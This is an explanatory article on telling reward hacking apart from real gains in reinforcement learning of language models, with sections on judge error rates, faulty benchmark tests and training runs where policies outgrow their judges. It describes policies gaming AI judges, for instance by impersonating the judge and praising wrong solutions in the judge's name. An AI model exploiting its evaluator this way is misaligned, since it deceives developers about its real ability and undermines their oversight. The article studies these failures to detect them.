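# Telling reward hacking apart from genuine gains that weaker held-out judges miss

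## What does it mean when training reward is high but held-out scores are low?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use it to improve large language models that have already learned from text, for instance at mathematics, programming or medical advice. The model being trained is called the policy, and the score it is trained to increase is called the training reward. That score may come from a reward model (a network that predicts which answers people prefer), an AI judge (a language model instructed to grade), a test suite, or a program that compares final answers with a key.

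Developers want outputs that are actually correct or good. A reference answer, a proof checker or a later outcome can establish this ground truth, but for many tasks none of these is available during training, so an imperfect evaluator supplies the reward. For the same reason, careful teams also keep a held-out judge, which scores the policy's outputs but never contributes to its training reward. Training therefore doesn't directly reward the policy for exploiting that judge's mistakes.

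Suppose a team trains a policy on mathematics problems with an AI judge as the source of reward. At three checkpoints (saved copies of the model) the team gives it the same 100 fresh problems, and both the training judge and a held-out judge mark every answer. The numbers are invented:

| Checkpoint | Answers the training judge accepts | Answers the held-out judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 50 | 48 |
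| Step 200 | 70 | 60 |
| Step 400 | 90 | 45 |

Both curves rise until step 200. After that, the training judge's curve keeps rising while the held-out curve drops below its starting point. This is a divergence, meaning that training reward rises while held-out scores stay flat or fall.

Real training runs show a similar pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, supplied the reward by grading each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to a separate set of medical questions. The score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%.

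### Why researchers read divergence as hacking

The usual diagnosis is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its training reward by exploiting the reward's errors instead of doing the intended task better. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as optimisation that shifts a policy towards outputs that maximise a proxy reward (the score that stands in for the true objective) while making performance on the true objective worse.

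Definitions of reward hacking differ on how much true quality has to suffer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao et al., 2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines hacking as growth in the expected bias over training without growth in expected true quality. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) is stricter and requires the policy to end up with less true reward than the base policy. Suppose a policy's accuracy climbs from 44% to 60% and then slips to 50%, while its reward rises throughout. The later stretch is hacking under the first definition but not under the second if the base policy is the one that scored 44%, because the final accuracy is still higher.

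Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, recorded a clear case of reward hacking, confirmed by reference answers. AI judges graded solutions to grade-school arithmetic problems without seeing the answer key. Over 150 steps of training against a judge with 3 billion parameters, a policy with half a billion raised its acceptance rate on 200 held-out problems from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy on them fell from 33% to 25%. The wrong answers that judges accept can be ordinary mistakes. One problem asked for the total of 5, 8 and 28 pictures. A somewhat larger policy set out the sum correctly but wrote 31 instead of 41, and a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted it.

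Without an answer key, a fall in the held-out score isn't enough to show that the policy is hacking. Early experiments avoided this problem by treating the held-out judge as correct by definition. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) trained policies against small reward models and measured quality with a larger "gold" reward model, whose output it defined as the ground truth. The gold score rose and then fell. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used the same setup, again with a gold model much larger than the models that supplied the reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still defines overoptimisation in terms of true reward, as a regime in which more proxy reward strictly decreases it.

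Outside such synthetic set-ups, nobody has the true reward to plot. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls the true reward an idealisation and asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures instead of treating that evaluation as an oracle. Wahi also treats a rising proxy with falling independent scores as a signal of overoptimisation, but not as a full definition of hacking, because an exploit may be present from the start or may raise the proxy without changing quality.

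Real held-out judges make mistakes, then. But a judge can make plenty of mistakes and still support the usual reading. Two rates describe its errors: the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. If a share $a$ of the outputs is correct, the share $S$ that the judge accepts is, on average,

$$S = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot a + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a).$$

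The raw score $S$ is a poor estimate of accuracy $a$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, $S$ overstates accuracy below 75% and understates it above. For a divergence, though, the direction of change matters, and $S$ rises and falls with $a$ as long as both rates stay fixed and the judge accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones. Under those conditions, a sustained fall in the held-out score must mean that accuracy fell. Yang and colleagues make a simpler version of this argument for their own run, where a fixed bias would shift the held-out curve by a constant and could not make it fall.

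A falling held-out score shows that the policy got worse only if the judge's error rates stay fixed during training. Suppose the held-out judge in the invented run has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 15%. At step 200, it accepts 60 of 100 answers, which corresponds to 60 correct answers (54 of them accepted, plus 6 of the 40 wrong ones). At step 400, it accepts 45, which corresponds to 40 correct answers, so the policy has got worse. But if the TPR has dropped to 52.5% by step 400 because the policy has started to solve problems by routes the judge cannot follow, the same 45 acceptances correspond to 80 correct answers. That is twice the accuracy implied by a constant TPR, with identical curves.

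Such a drop is possible in principle: judges recognise correct answers less often on harder problems, as *Variation in Verification* (2025) found. The usual reading therefore rests on an assumption, that the held-out judges are at least as competent as the policy on the outputs in question. The difference in task skill between the policy and a judge is the capability gap. (Skill at solving is only a stand-in for what matters here, which is skill at telling right from wrong. Someone who could not have found a proof may still be able to check it.)

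In most published runs, it is reasonable to assume that the held-out judge's errors don't change with the policy, because researchers train a small policy and hold out a much larger judge. Yang and colleagues used this setup, but they acknowledge that the shape of the curves cannot rule out that the judge's errors changed. They also examined the outputs and found that late in training the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which meet structural criteria but add little content. This is much better evidence of hacking than the curves alone. The assumption needs checking when a developer trains the strongest model available, because there is no larger judge to hold out.

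### The rival explanations

If the policy is exploiting the training judge, true quality is flat or falling and the low held-out score is accurate. Sometimes the exploitation is obvious from the outputs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on competition-style mathematics with a weaker AI model as judge. The policy began inserting commentary that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its outputs contained it. This and other tricks coincided with high reward for wrong answers.

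The opposite possibility is a missed gain, a real improvement that the held-out judges fail to credit because they cannot recognise it. This is likely only if the training reward carries information that the held-out judges lack, for example from an answer key, a proof checker or a stronger judge. If the reward comes from an AI judge no better than the held-out ones, a high score is little evidence of a gain. Missed gains need not be sophisticated. A checker that compares strings may mark "0.5" wrong when the key has "1/2", an example from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors. A policy that improves but also changes its notation could lose points with a held-out checker like this.

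The training and held-out evaluators may also apply different criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), three leading AI models compared a trained medical policy with the model it started from. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the training rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. Because the same models judged both times, a difference in competence cannot explain the reversal. Criteria that reward the presence of something made up 90.2% of the rubric's weight, and the policy's answers had become more complete but also wordier, less relevant and less accurate.

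Mahmoud and colleagues count this as hacking of the rubric, and the drop in factual accuracy makes that hard to dispute. But the label depends on what the developers wanted, because when criteria differ, "true quality" has no single value until someone says which criteria count. If the developers wanted exhaustive answers and a held-out judge marked the policy down only for length, quality improved by their own standard.

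Finally, the held-out test may differ from the training tasks, and the policy's improvement on the problems it trained on may not carry over. The training reward and the held-out score can then both be accurate. Kenton and colleagues split their problems at random into training and validation halves, and in one version they based the reward on true reference answers instead of an AI judge. The gap between training and validation reward was much larger in that version. Checking final answers against a key leaves little to exploit, so a failure to generalise is the likelier cause, though they do not claim to understand the gap.

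When both judges grade the same answers, a gap between their scores can't come from a change of tasks. Yang and colleagues report average scores for steps 400 to 600 of their medical run. The training judge gave the policy about 98% on the training questions and about 68% on the separate benchmark, while the stronger judge gave those same benchmark answers 28%. Comparing only the 98% with the 28% would wrongly attribute to the judges about 30 points that come from the change of questions and rubrics.

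Several of these explanations can hold in the same run, each for different outputs. In a medical run with a weak training judge, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the rubric criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. Three reference models unanimously rejected 39% of those credits early in training and 65% by the end. At least one reference model still supported about a third of the new credits at the end, and some of these probably reflected real progress, even though the run was by then mostly exploitation.

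### Which outputs are in dispute

Since the causes can mix, the useful unit is the single output and not the curve. Each output gets two verdicts, which gives four cells. Here are the 100 answers from step 400 of the invented run:

| | Held-out judge accepts | Held-out judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Training judge accepts** | 42 | 48 (disputed outputs) |
| **Training judge rejects** | 3 | 7 |

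The disputed outputs are those that the training reward scores high and the held-out judge scores low. If scores are graded, a team has to pick cut-offs or apply the table to single rubric criteria. Whether the gain is genuine depends mostly on how many of the 48 disputed outputs are correct. If the policy has 40 correct answers in all and the held-out judge still accepts 90% of them, it rejects only 4 correct answers, so at most 4 of the disputed outputs are correct. If the policy has 80 correct answers and the judge's TPR has dropped to 52.5%, it rejects 38 correct answers. At most 7 of those can be among the outputs that both judges reject, so at least 31 of the 48 disputed outputs are correct. Checking whether even a handful of the disputed outputs are correct would help a lot in telling these two cases apart.

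The opposite case, where only the held-out judge accepts, tends to be rare in a run of this kind. When Yang and colleagues broke their results down by criterion, they found that in at most 3.1% of cases the stronger judge gave credit and the training judge withheld it.

Agreement between the judges is weaker evidence of a genuine gain than it looks, because the 42 answers that both accept may include exploits that work on both. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against reasoning judges produced outputs that also fooled the held-out gold judge, and reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark. This kind of hacking doesn't make the two curves diverge, so comparing them will not detect it.

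When training reward and held-out scores diverge, a team can misjudge the cause in two ways. A false alarm is mistaking a genuine gain for reward hacking, which leads the team to stop or roll back a run that was working. A miss is mistaking reward hacking for a genuine gain, which leads the team to keep training, or release, a model that has mainly become better at getting past its judge. If a held-out judge misses a genuine gain and the team concludes that the model is reward hacking, the team's error is a false alarm.

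## In which direction do weaker judges err?

A held-out judge can reject a correct output, which lowers its true positive rate (TPR) and can make real progress look like reward hacking. It can also accept a wrong output, which raises its false positive rate (FPR) and can make hacking look like a genuine gain.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues measured both rates in *Variation in Verification*, on problems with known answers. They used each of 15 models, GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, as both a solver and a judge. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 multiple-choice questions testing college-level knowledge, and 901 in natural-language reasoning. Each solver attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the share of correct attempts, averaged over all solvers. Each judge then read eight sampled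 attempts per solver and problem, half of them correct where possible, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The judges never saw the reference answers, so they were in the same position as a held-out judge on a task without an answer key.

### Correct answers to hard problems

Judges accepted correct answers less often as problems got harder, across model families and in all three subjects. How often they rejected wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. In their survey of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi report this study's false rejection rates as 49.0% for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest. A rejection is therefore much better evidence that an answer is wrong when the problem is easy than when it is hard.

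The main explanation is that a judge without an answer key often solves the problem itself and compares answers, so if it gets the problem wrong, a correct answer looks wrong to it. In one of the hardest mathematics problems, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks either of the two balls that now share a colour, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. A solver with only 3 billion parameters got this right. GPT-4o, acting as judge, acknowledged the six possible outcomes and the two favourable ones, but gave the correct probability as 1/5 and rejected the solution.

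GPT-4o was much stronger than the policy it judged. So even a judge that is stronger than the policy can reject a correct answer, if the judge gets the problem wrong.

To see how common this is, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search GPT-4o's verdicts for mistakes in the judge's own solving. In the hard set, 39.1% of false rejections contained one. Such mistakes are a large cause of false rejections, but they don't explain about three in five of them, and GPT-4.1-mini also makes mistakes in its labeling.

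A few of the remaining cases may stem from a flawed answer key. One logic problem states that platypuses are mammals without teeth, and asks whether it follows that they are reptiles. The key's answer is "uncertain", presumably because the premises never state that a mammal cannot be a reptile. A judge with 72 billion parameters rejected that answer in favor of "no". The study counts this as a false rejection, though many careful people would also answer "no".

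On hard natural-language reasoning problems, judges did worse than guessing. They were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of wrong answers rejected, which is 50% for random guessing. Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to questions with few options. Suppose a question has three options, and the judge always picks a wrong one and accepts only answers that match its own. It rejects every correct answer and, if the wrong answers split evenly between the two wrong options, accepts half of them. Its balanced accuracy is (0% + 50%) / 2 = 25%. With ten options, the same judge would reject eight ninths of the wrong answers and score 44%, which is close to chance. Judges did not score below chance on the ten-option knowledge questions or the open-ended mathematics problems.

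A held-out judge's balanced accuracy is below 50% exactly when its TPR is smaller than its FPR. In that case, the held-out score falls as the policy improves, even if the judge's error rates stay fixed.

In mathematics, balanced accuracy on hard problems levelled off at about 65%. At that level, a judge accepts correct answers 30 percentage points more often than incorrect ones, so if ten answers changed from wrong to right, it would accept about three more. Its score would greatly understate the improvement but would still rise. These are averages, and a particular judge may well do worse than chance on some kinds of problem. Still, difficulty alone seems more likely to flatten a held-out curve in mathematics than to make it fall.

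Replacing the judge with a better solver helps less on hard problems than on medium ones. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with solving. Among mathematics problems that solvers got right 20% to 30% of the time, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both levelled off at about 70% as judges. Two models that reason at length before giving a verdict also accepted fewer correct answers as problems got harder.

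*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026) found that language models are often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks, even though checking is easier than solving for some problems, such as factoring a number. An answer key removes much of the difficulty. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave 16 models, none above 14 billion parameters, the reference answer along with each solution. The best judges agreed with a programmatic check on 92% to 97% of the mathematics solutions, but on only 76% to 80% of the solutions to a common-sense test.

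### Wrong answers from stronger models

How often a judge accepts wrong answers (its FPR) depends on which model wrote them. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, a better solver than the judge. For this comparison, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every solver had produced at least one wrong answer, so a difference in the problems cannot account for the change.

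Stronger solvers make mistakes that are harder to see. Llama-3.1-8B, asked for the probability that two randomly chosen primes have an even sum, correctly noted that a 2 and an odd prime give an odd sum. A few lines later it counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. Even a judge that can't solve the problem can see this contradiction. A strong solver is more likely to overlook a case at the start and then reason consistently to a wrong result. Across 98,782 wrong answers, surface-level errors, which included contradictions, basic arithmetic errors and missing final answers, became rarer as solvers improved.

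The effect on a held-out score can be large. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct and the judge has a TPR of 90%. With an FPR of 32%, the judge accepts 61% of all answers. With an FPR of 83%, it accepts 86.5%, so the held-out score is 25.5 points higher even though the policy is no more accurate. If accuracy then rises from 50% to 80%, the score gains only another two points.

A weaker judge therefore accepts too many polished errors and also rejects correct work on problems too hard for it. Accepting polished errors raises held-out scores, which hides reward hacking instead of producing a gap between training and held-out scores. Polished errors are also under-represented among the disputed outputs, because the held-out judge has accepted most of them. The disputed outputs are a mixture of errors the judge can see and correct work it can't follow.

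Judges accepted correct answers slightly more often when they came from stronger solvers, which appears to count against missed gains. But this comparison covers only problems that every solver, down to the 2-billion-parameter one, got right at least once in 64 attempts. It excludes problems that only the strongest models can solve, where missed gains would be most likely.

The solvers in this study were also not trained against the judges, and a policy that is may be much more reliable at finding errors the judge accepts. In a student project, *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored "Private" Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, Park found that a weaker judge used to train a policy over-rewarded plausible code and almost never under-rewarded correct code.

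### Answer checkers, test suites and AI judges

Many held-out evaluators are ordinary programs, and their errors have different causes. An unexpected format can defeat a rule-based answer checker, but a wrong answer rarely happens to match the key. A test suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs, so a defect that none of them triggers goes unnoticed. An AI judge reads the argument, which gives a convincing but wrong argument a chance to succeed. The rates that Gupta and Joshi collected mostly fit this picture:

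| Evaluator | Usual error | Example | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | Rejects correct answers | On one mathematics benchmark, 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances | One checker accepts answers that are off by one when the reference is 10,000 or larger |
| Test suite | Accepts wrong programs | The original tests of one benchmark accept 15.3% of programs that an extended suite rejects | Tests written by AI models to repair weak suites were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the reference solution |
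| AI judge | Accepts wrong answers | On the same mathematics benchmark, 33.6% false acceptances and 16.2% false rejections | A reward model for mathematics accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones |

Exceptions are frequent enough that the type of evaluator gives only a first guess at the direction of error. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction depends on what the evaluator checks and who built it. It also depends on the subject. Rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science, where an answer can take many more forms. Configuration matters too. Four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers were tested on the same rewrites, all mathematically identical to the reference answer, and their acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%.

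Making tests stricter can cause them to reject correct fixes as well as wrong ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems for models to fix. The researchers found that the new tests for 53 problems required behaviour specific to the reference fix, and they revised or removed those tests. The strengthened suite then rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 fixes that had passed the original tests, about one in five. In a sample of 100 rejected fixes, 47% had faulty logic and 35% were incomplete.

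That is good evidence that the original tests let a lot of bad code through. How much good code the new tests reject is less clear. *SWE-ABS* presents the 53 problems out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) objects that this is the share of problems with faulty added tests, not the share of correct fixes rejected. A single over-strict test might reject nearly every valid alternative or almost none. Closer inspection of the extended benchmark in the table also found that only about half of the supposedly wrong programs were wrong.

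People can be stricter than tests for other reasons. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and would not have accepted many that passed the tests. A maintainer may turn down working code because it is hard to maintain, so the disagreement partly reflects different criteria.

When an AI model writes a checker, it may produce false rejections simply because it rejects everything. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that models had written to check whether AI agents had completed their tasks. Depending on the model, 87.9% to 96.0% of false rejections came from checkers that rejected every test case for a task, whether right or wrong. A team can look for this in its own data. If a checker has rejected every solution to a task, including known correct ones, its rejections on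 that task provide no information about the policy.

### Newer models and unfamiliar text

A judge may also become less accurate as the models it judges improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. The weaker models solved 17% to 26% of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and the stronger models solved 42% to 50%. In each test, the judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model and had to pick the better one. All nine judges, one for each combination of three base models and three training methods, did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

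Part of that loss could occur because stronger models' mistakes are harder for anyone to spot. The researchers therefore also trained judges on the stronger models' answers and gave them the same test. These judges beat the stale ones in all nine comparisons, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so the age of the training data matters. But the judges had to choose between two answers, so the experiment cannot show whether a stale judge becomes too strict or too lenient. It shows only that the judge's error rates shift, which undermines the assumption that they stay fixed while a policy improves.

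Singh and colleagues also found that nearly all judges did worse on questions that hadn't appeared in their training than on questions that had, in one case by 10.2 points. A judge tuned on last year's problems may look much more reliable on those than on the problems the policy is now attempting.

Judges might also mark down work because it looks unfamiliar, which would make them miss gains if a policy found new methods. Researchers often measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict each successive word. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a judge's scores on 11 qualities of a text with the text's perplexity under the same model. All 11 correlations were negative, so less predictable texts tended to score lower, even for originality and novelty, where one would expect the reverse.

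This is suggestive, but unpredictable text is often worse. Improbable text sampled from a model tends to be incoherent, for example, and a judge should score it lower. Comparing judges with people gives better evidence. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, cite earlier work in which AI judges scored predictable text higher than human raters did. Their own experiment tested whether the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant strengthens this tendency.

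They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through that training and had each version compare pairs of short stories. When the judges were asked which story was better, training did not increase any judge's preference for the more predictable one by even one percentage point, though the data do not rule out an increase of about five points for the most unequal pairs. Training did make the judges more sensitive to length and to the order in which they saw the stories.

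Neither experiment used tasks with correct or incorrect answers. Judges may also reject a sound proof or a working program *because* its approach is unusual. This is plausible but still mostly conjecture, and the rejections on hard problems would look much the same whether or not the unusual approach caused them.

### When the evaluator was wrong

Some evaluators have marked a substantial amount of correct work as wrong, which researchers usually discovered by rechecking the rejected outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as incorrect training labels. Of these, 16.4% were actually correct, because the reference answers were incomplete or the checker failed to recognise an equivalent form. Another team audited 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The checker had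 rejected most of these because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

The best-documented case is in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best scores on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures. It selected 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each one. Another team re-checked any problem that an engineer flagged.

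The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one test imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a valid fix that used another name failed before the test checked its behavior. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one such problem, the tests covered three bugs when the description mentioned only one, in a mathematical function.

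OpenAI chose these problems because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty problems it found make up about 16% of all 500, and the unaudited problems may contain more. These faults remained even though three experts had examined each candidate problem to remove them when OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024.

The faulty tests also gave some models an advantage over others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. A model that remembers the original fix passes a test like this, while one that writes an equally good fix from scratch fails, so a higher score can reflect exposure to the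 answer more than skill.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, AI agents with access to the code investigated the flagged ones, and five engineers reviewed each task separately. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, while the agents and a supervising researcher identified 200.

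Auditors disagree about whether SWE-Bench Pro's tests are too lenient or too strict. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random problems, found that the most common fault was leniency, with some tests barely checking the required function. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports the opposite tendency, with the tests rejecting 24% of correct solutions and accepting 8.5% of wrong ones. Those figures deserve some caution because they come from Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark and used an AI judge to decide what was correct.

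The two results can both be right, because one audit counts faults in the tests and the other counts wrong verdicts on solutions. A lenient test gives a wrong verdict only when a model submits a wrong solution whose defect the test doesn't cover. To learn how often a held-out evaluator is wrong about a particular policy, a team has to check the evaluator's verdicts on that policy's outputs.

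## What happens when a policy is trained against a judge it can outgrow?

Most of the error rates so far come from judges reading answers that nobody had optimised to win their approval. Training against a judge changes the answers, so the judge's error rates can change too. To measure this, researchers train a policy on a judge's verdicts, using problems with known answers. They record how many of the policy's answers are correct, but don't use this in the reward.

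### Overtaking the judge, then exploiting it

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, chose a policy that could overtake its judge. The policy was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The policy reasoned in private and then wrote out a solution. The judge saw only the question and that solution, and gave eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable verdicts. (The paper is mainly about adding an opponent that criticises each solution, but the runs described here had none.)

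The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Over three runs, it peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the reward kept rising. A single run that used true answers for the reward peaked at 77.3%.

So the policy first made a real gain by learning from a judge that could not solve as many problems. A judge's verdicts can improve a policy as long as the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and this policy had more ability than its starting score suggested. The reward also rose during this phase, so the weaker judge's verdicts reflected at least some of the improvement.

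To track how well the verdicts matched the truth, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It takes into account both the correct answers that the judge accepts or rejects and the wrong answers that it accepts or rejects. With $a$ for the share of answers that are correct and $S$ for the share that the judge accepts, as in the first section, it can be written in terms of the judge's true and false positive rates:

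$$\mathrm{MCC} = (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{S(1-S)}}$$

The MCC is 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. If 700 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, the MCC is 0.69. If the judge later accepts 98% of the correct answers and 90% of the wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.18. The share of right verdicts falls only from 87% to 72%, which makes the judge look better than it is, because accepting every answer would score 70%.

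Kenton and colleagues use a falling MCC to measure reward hacking, but that is too broad on its own, because the MCC also falls when a judge rejects more correct work. This happens in the version of the first section's invented run where the policy has 80 correct answers at step 400 and the judge can't follow many of them. The MCC falls from 0.75 at step 200 to 0.30 at step 400, though the policy isn't hacking the judge. The real runs did involve hacking, because the reward rose as the judge accepted more answers while fewer of them were correct.

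The MCC fell steadily, so the policy was probably learning to fool the judge while it was still getting better at mathematics. Just after the peak, the policy could solve more problems than its judge and was also exploiting it. Calling the whole run either a genuine gain or reward hacking would therefore be partly wrong.

One solution from late in training shows the exploitation. In the problem, a boss adds nine letters to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary always types the top one. At lunch, we know only that letter 8 has been typed. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The policy assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or may receive it after typing some of the other remaining letters. The solution also included praise for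 its logic, attributed to the judge. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted it. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the policy learns persuasion more readily than mathematics because an exploitable error in the judge is much the same across all questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to the question. They found some evidence for this when they trained on only a fifth of the problems. The policy that learned from true answers did much worse on new problems than it had with the full set, while the policy that learned from the judge declined less.

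Simple changes to the set-up made things worse. The policy hacked the judge faster when the judge had to pick the better of two solutions. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues write that every policy they trained directly on a judge's rewards learned to hack the judge. They hypothesise that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something is added to prevent it.

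Accuracy followed a similar path in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), where a model learned from its own evaluations of its answers. Accuracy improved at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. A team with no reliable labels would have no way to see that drop. Giving the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse, which is encouraging for teams that can get only a few reliable labels.

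### When acceptance rises and accuracy doesn't

The arithmetic run in the first section is one of many by Wang, who found that policies exploited their judges without clearly improving first. The study tested 12 pairings of two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and eight judges. Each judge gave a one-word verdict without reasoning first. The table shows some results on 200 held-out problems, averaged over repeated runs.

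| Policy | Source of reward | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Answers the judge accepts, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | OLMo-2, 1 billion | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| 0.5 billion | True answers | 33% → 32% | not reported |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
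| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| 1.5 billion | True answers | 61% → 65% | not reported |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang logged it. Average accuracy never rose more than 4 points at any checkpoint in any pairing, which is about one standard error with 200 problems. Accuracy may have improved slightly, but by far too little to explain the rise in acceptance.

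A small policy may have little to gain from such short training, so a flat accuracy curve doesn't by itself show that the judge is at fault. To check, Wang repeated the training with true answers as the reward and tested the resulting policies on 500 problems. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges' rewards do explain why its accuracy failed to rise. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), so its failure to improve may have nothing to do with the judges. However, its accuracy collapsed to 2% under the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge and barely changed with true answers, which suggests that this judge's rewards caused the loss.

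Most of the exploits were ordinary mistakes. Wang examined 220 answers that the judge had accepted and the answer checker had marked wrong. In 127, the policy had set up the problem incorrectly, and in 54 it had made an arithmetic error. Someone looking for tricks such as impersonating the judge would have found nothing, and might have concluded that the policy was not hacking.

Accuracy also rose in a way that could easily be mistaken for learning. A language model can answer by always choosing the most likely next word, which is called greedy decoding, or by sampling words at random according to their probabilities. Training uses sampling because the algorithm needs varied attempts to compare. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the accuracy of these sampled answers rose early in training. With the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and the 7-billion-parameter judge, for example, it rose from 50% to a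 peak of 72%.

To check whether the policies had learned to solve more problems, Wang tested checkpoints with both sampled and greedy decoding. After 50 steps against the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy's accuracy on held-out problems was up 23 points with sampling but only 3.5 points with greedy decoding (interval −2.4 to 9.4). The policy had mostly become more consistent in giving the answers it already gave most often. Suppose a policy's most common answer is right on 60 of 100 problems, but it gives that answer only half the time and is otherwise wrong. Its sampled accuracy is 30%. If it starts giving its most common answer 90% of the time, sampled accuracy rises to 54%, even though it can't solve any new problems.

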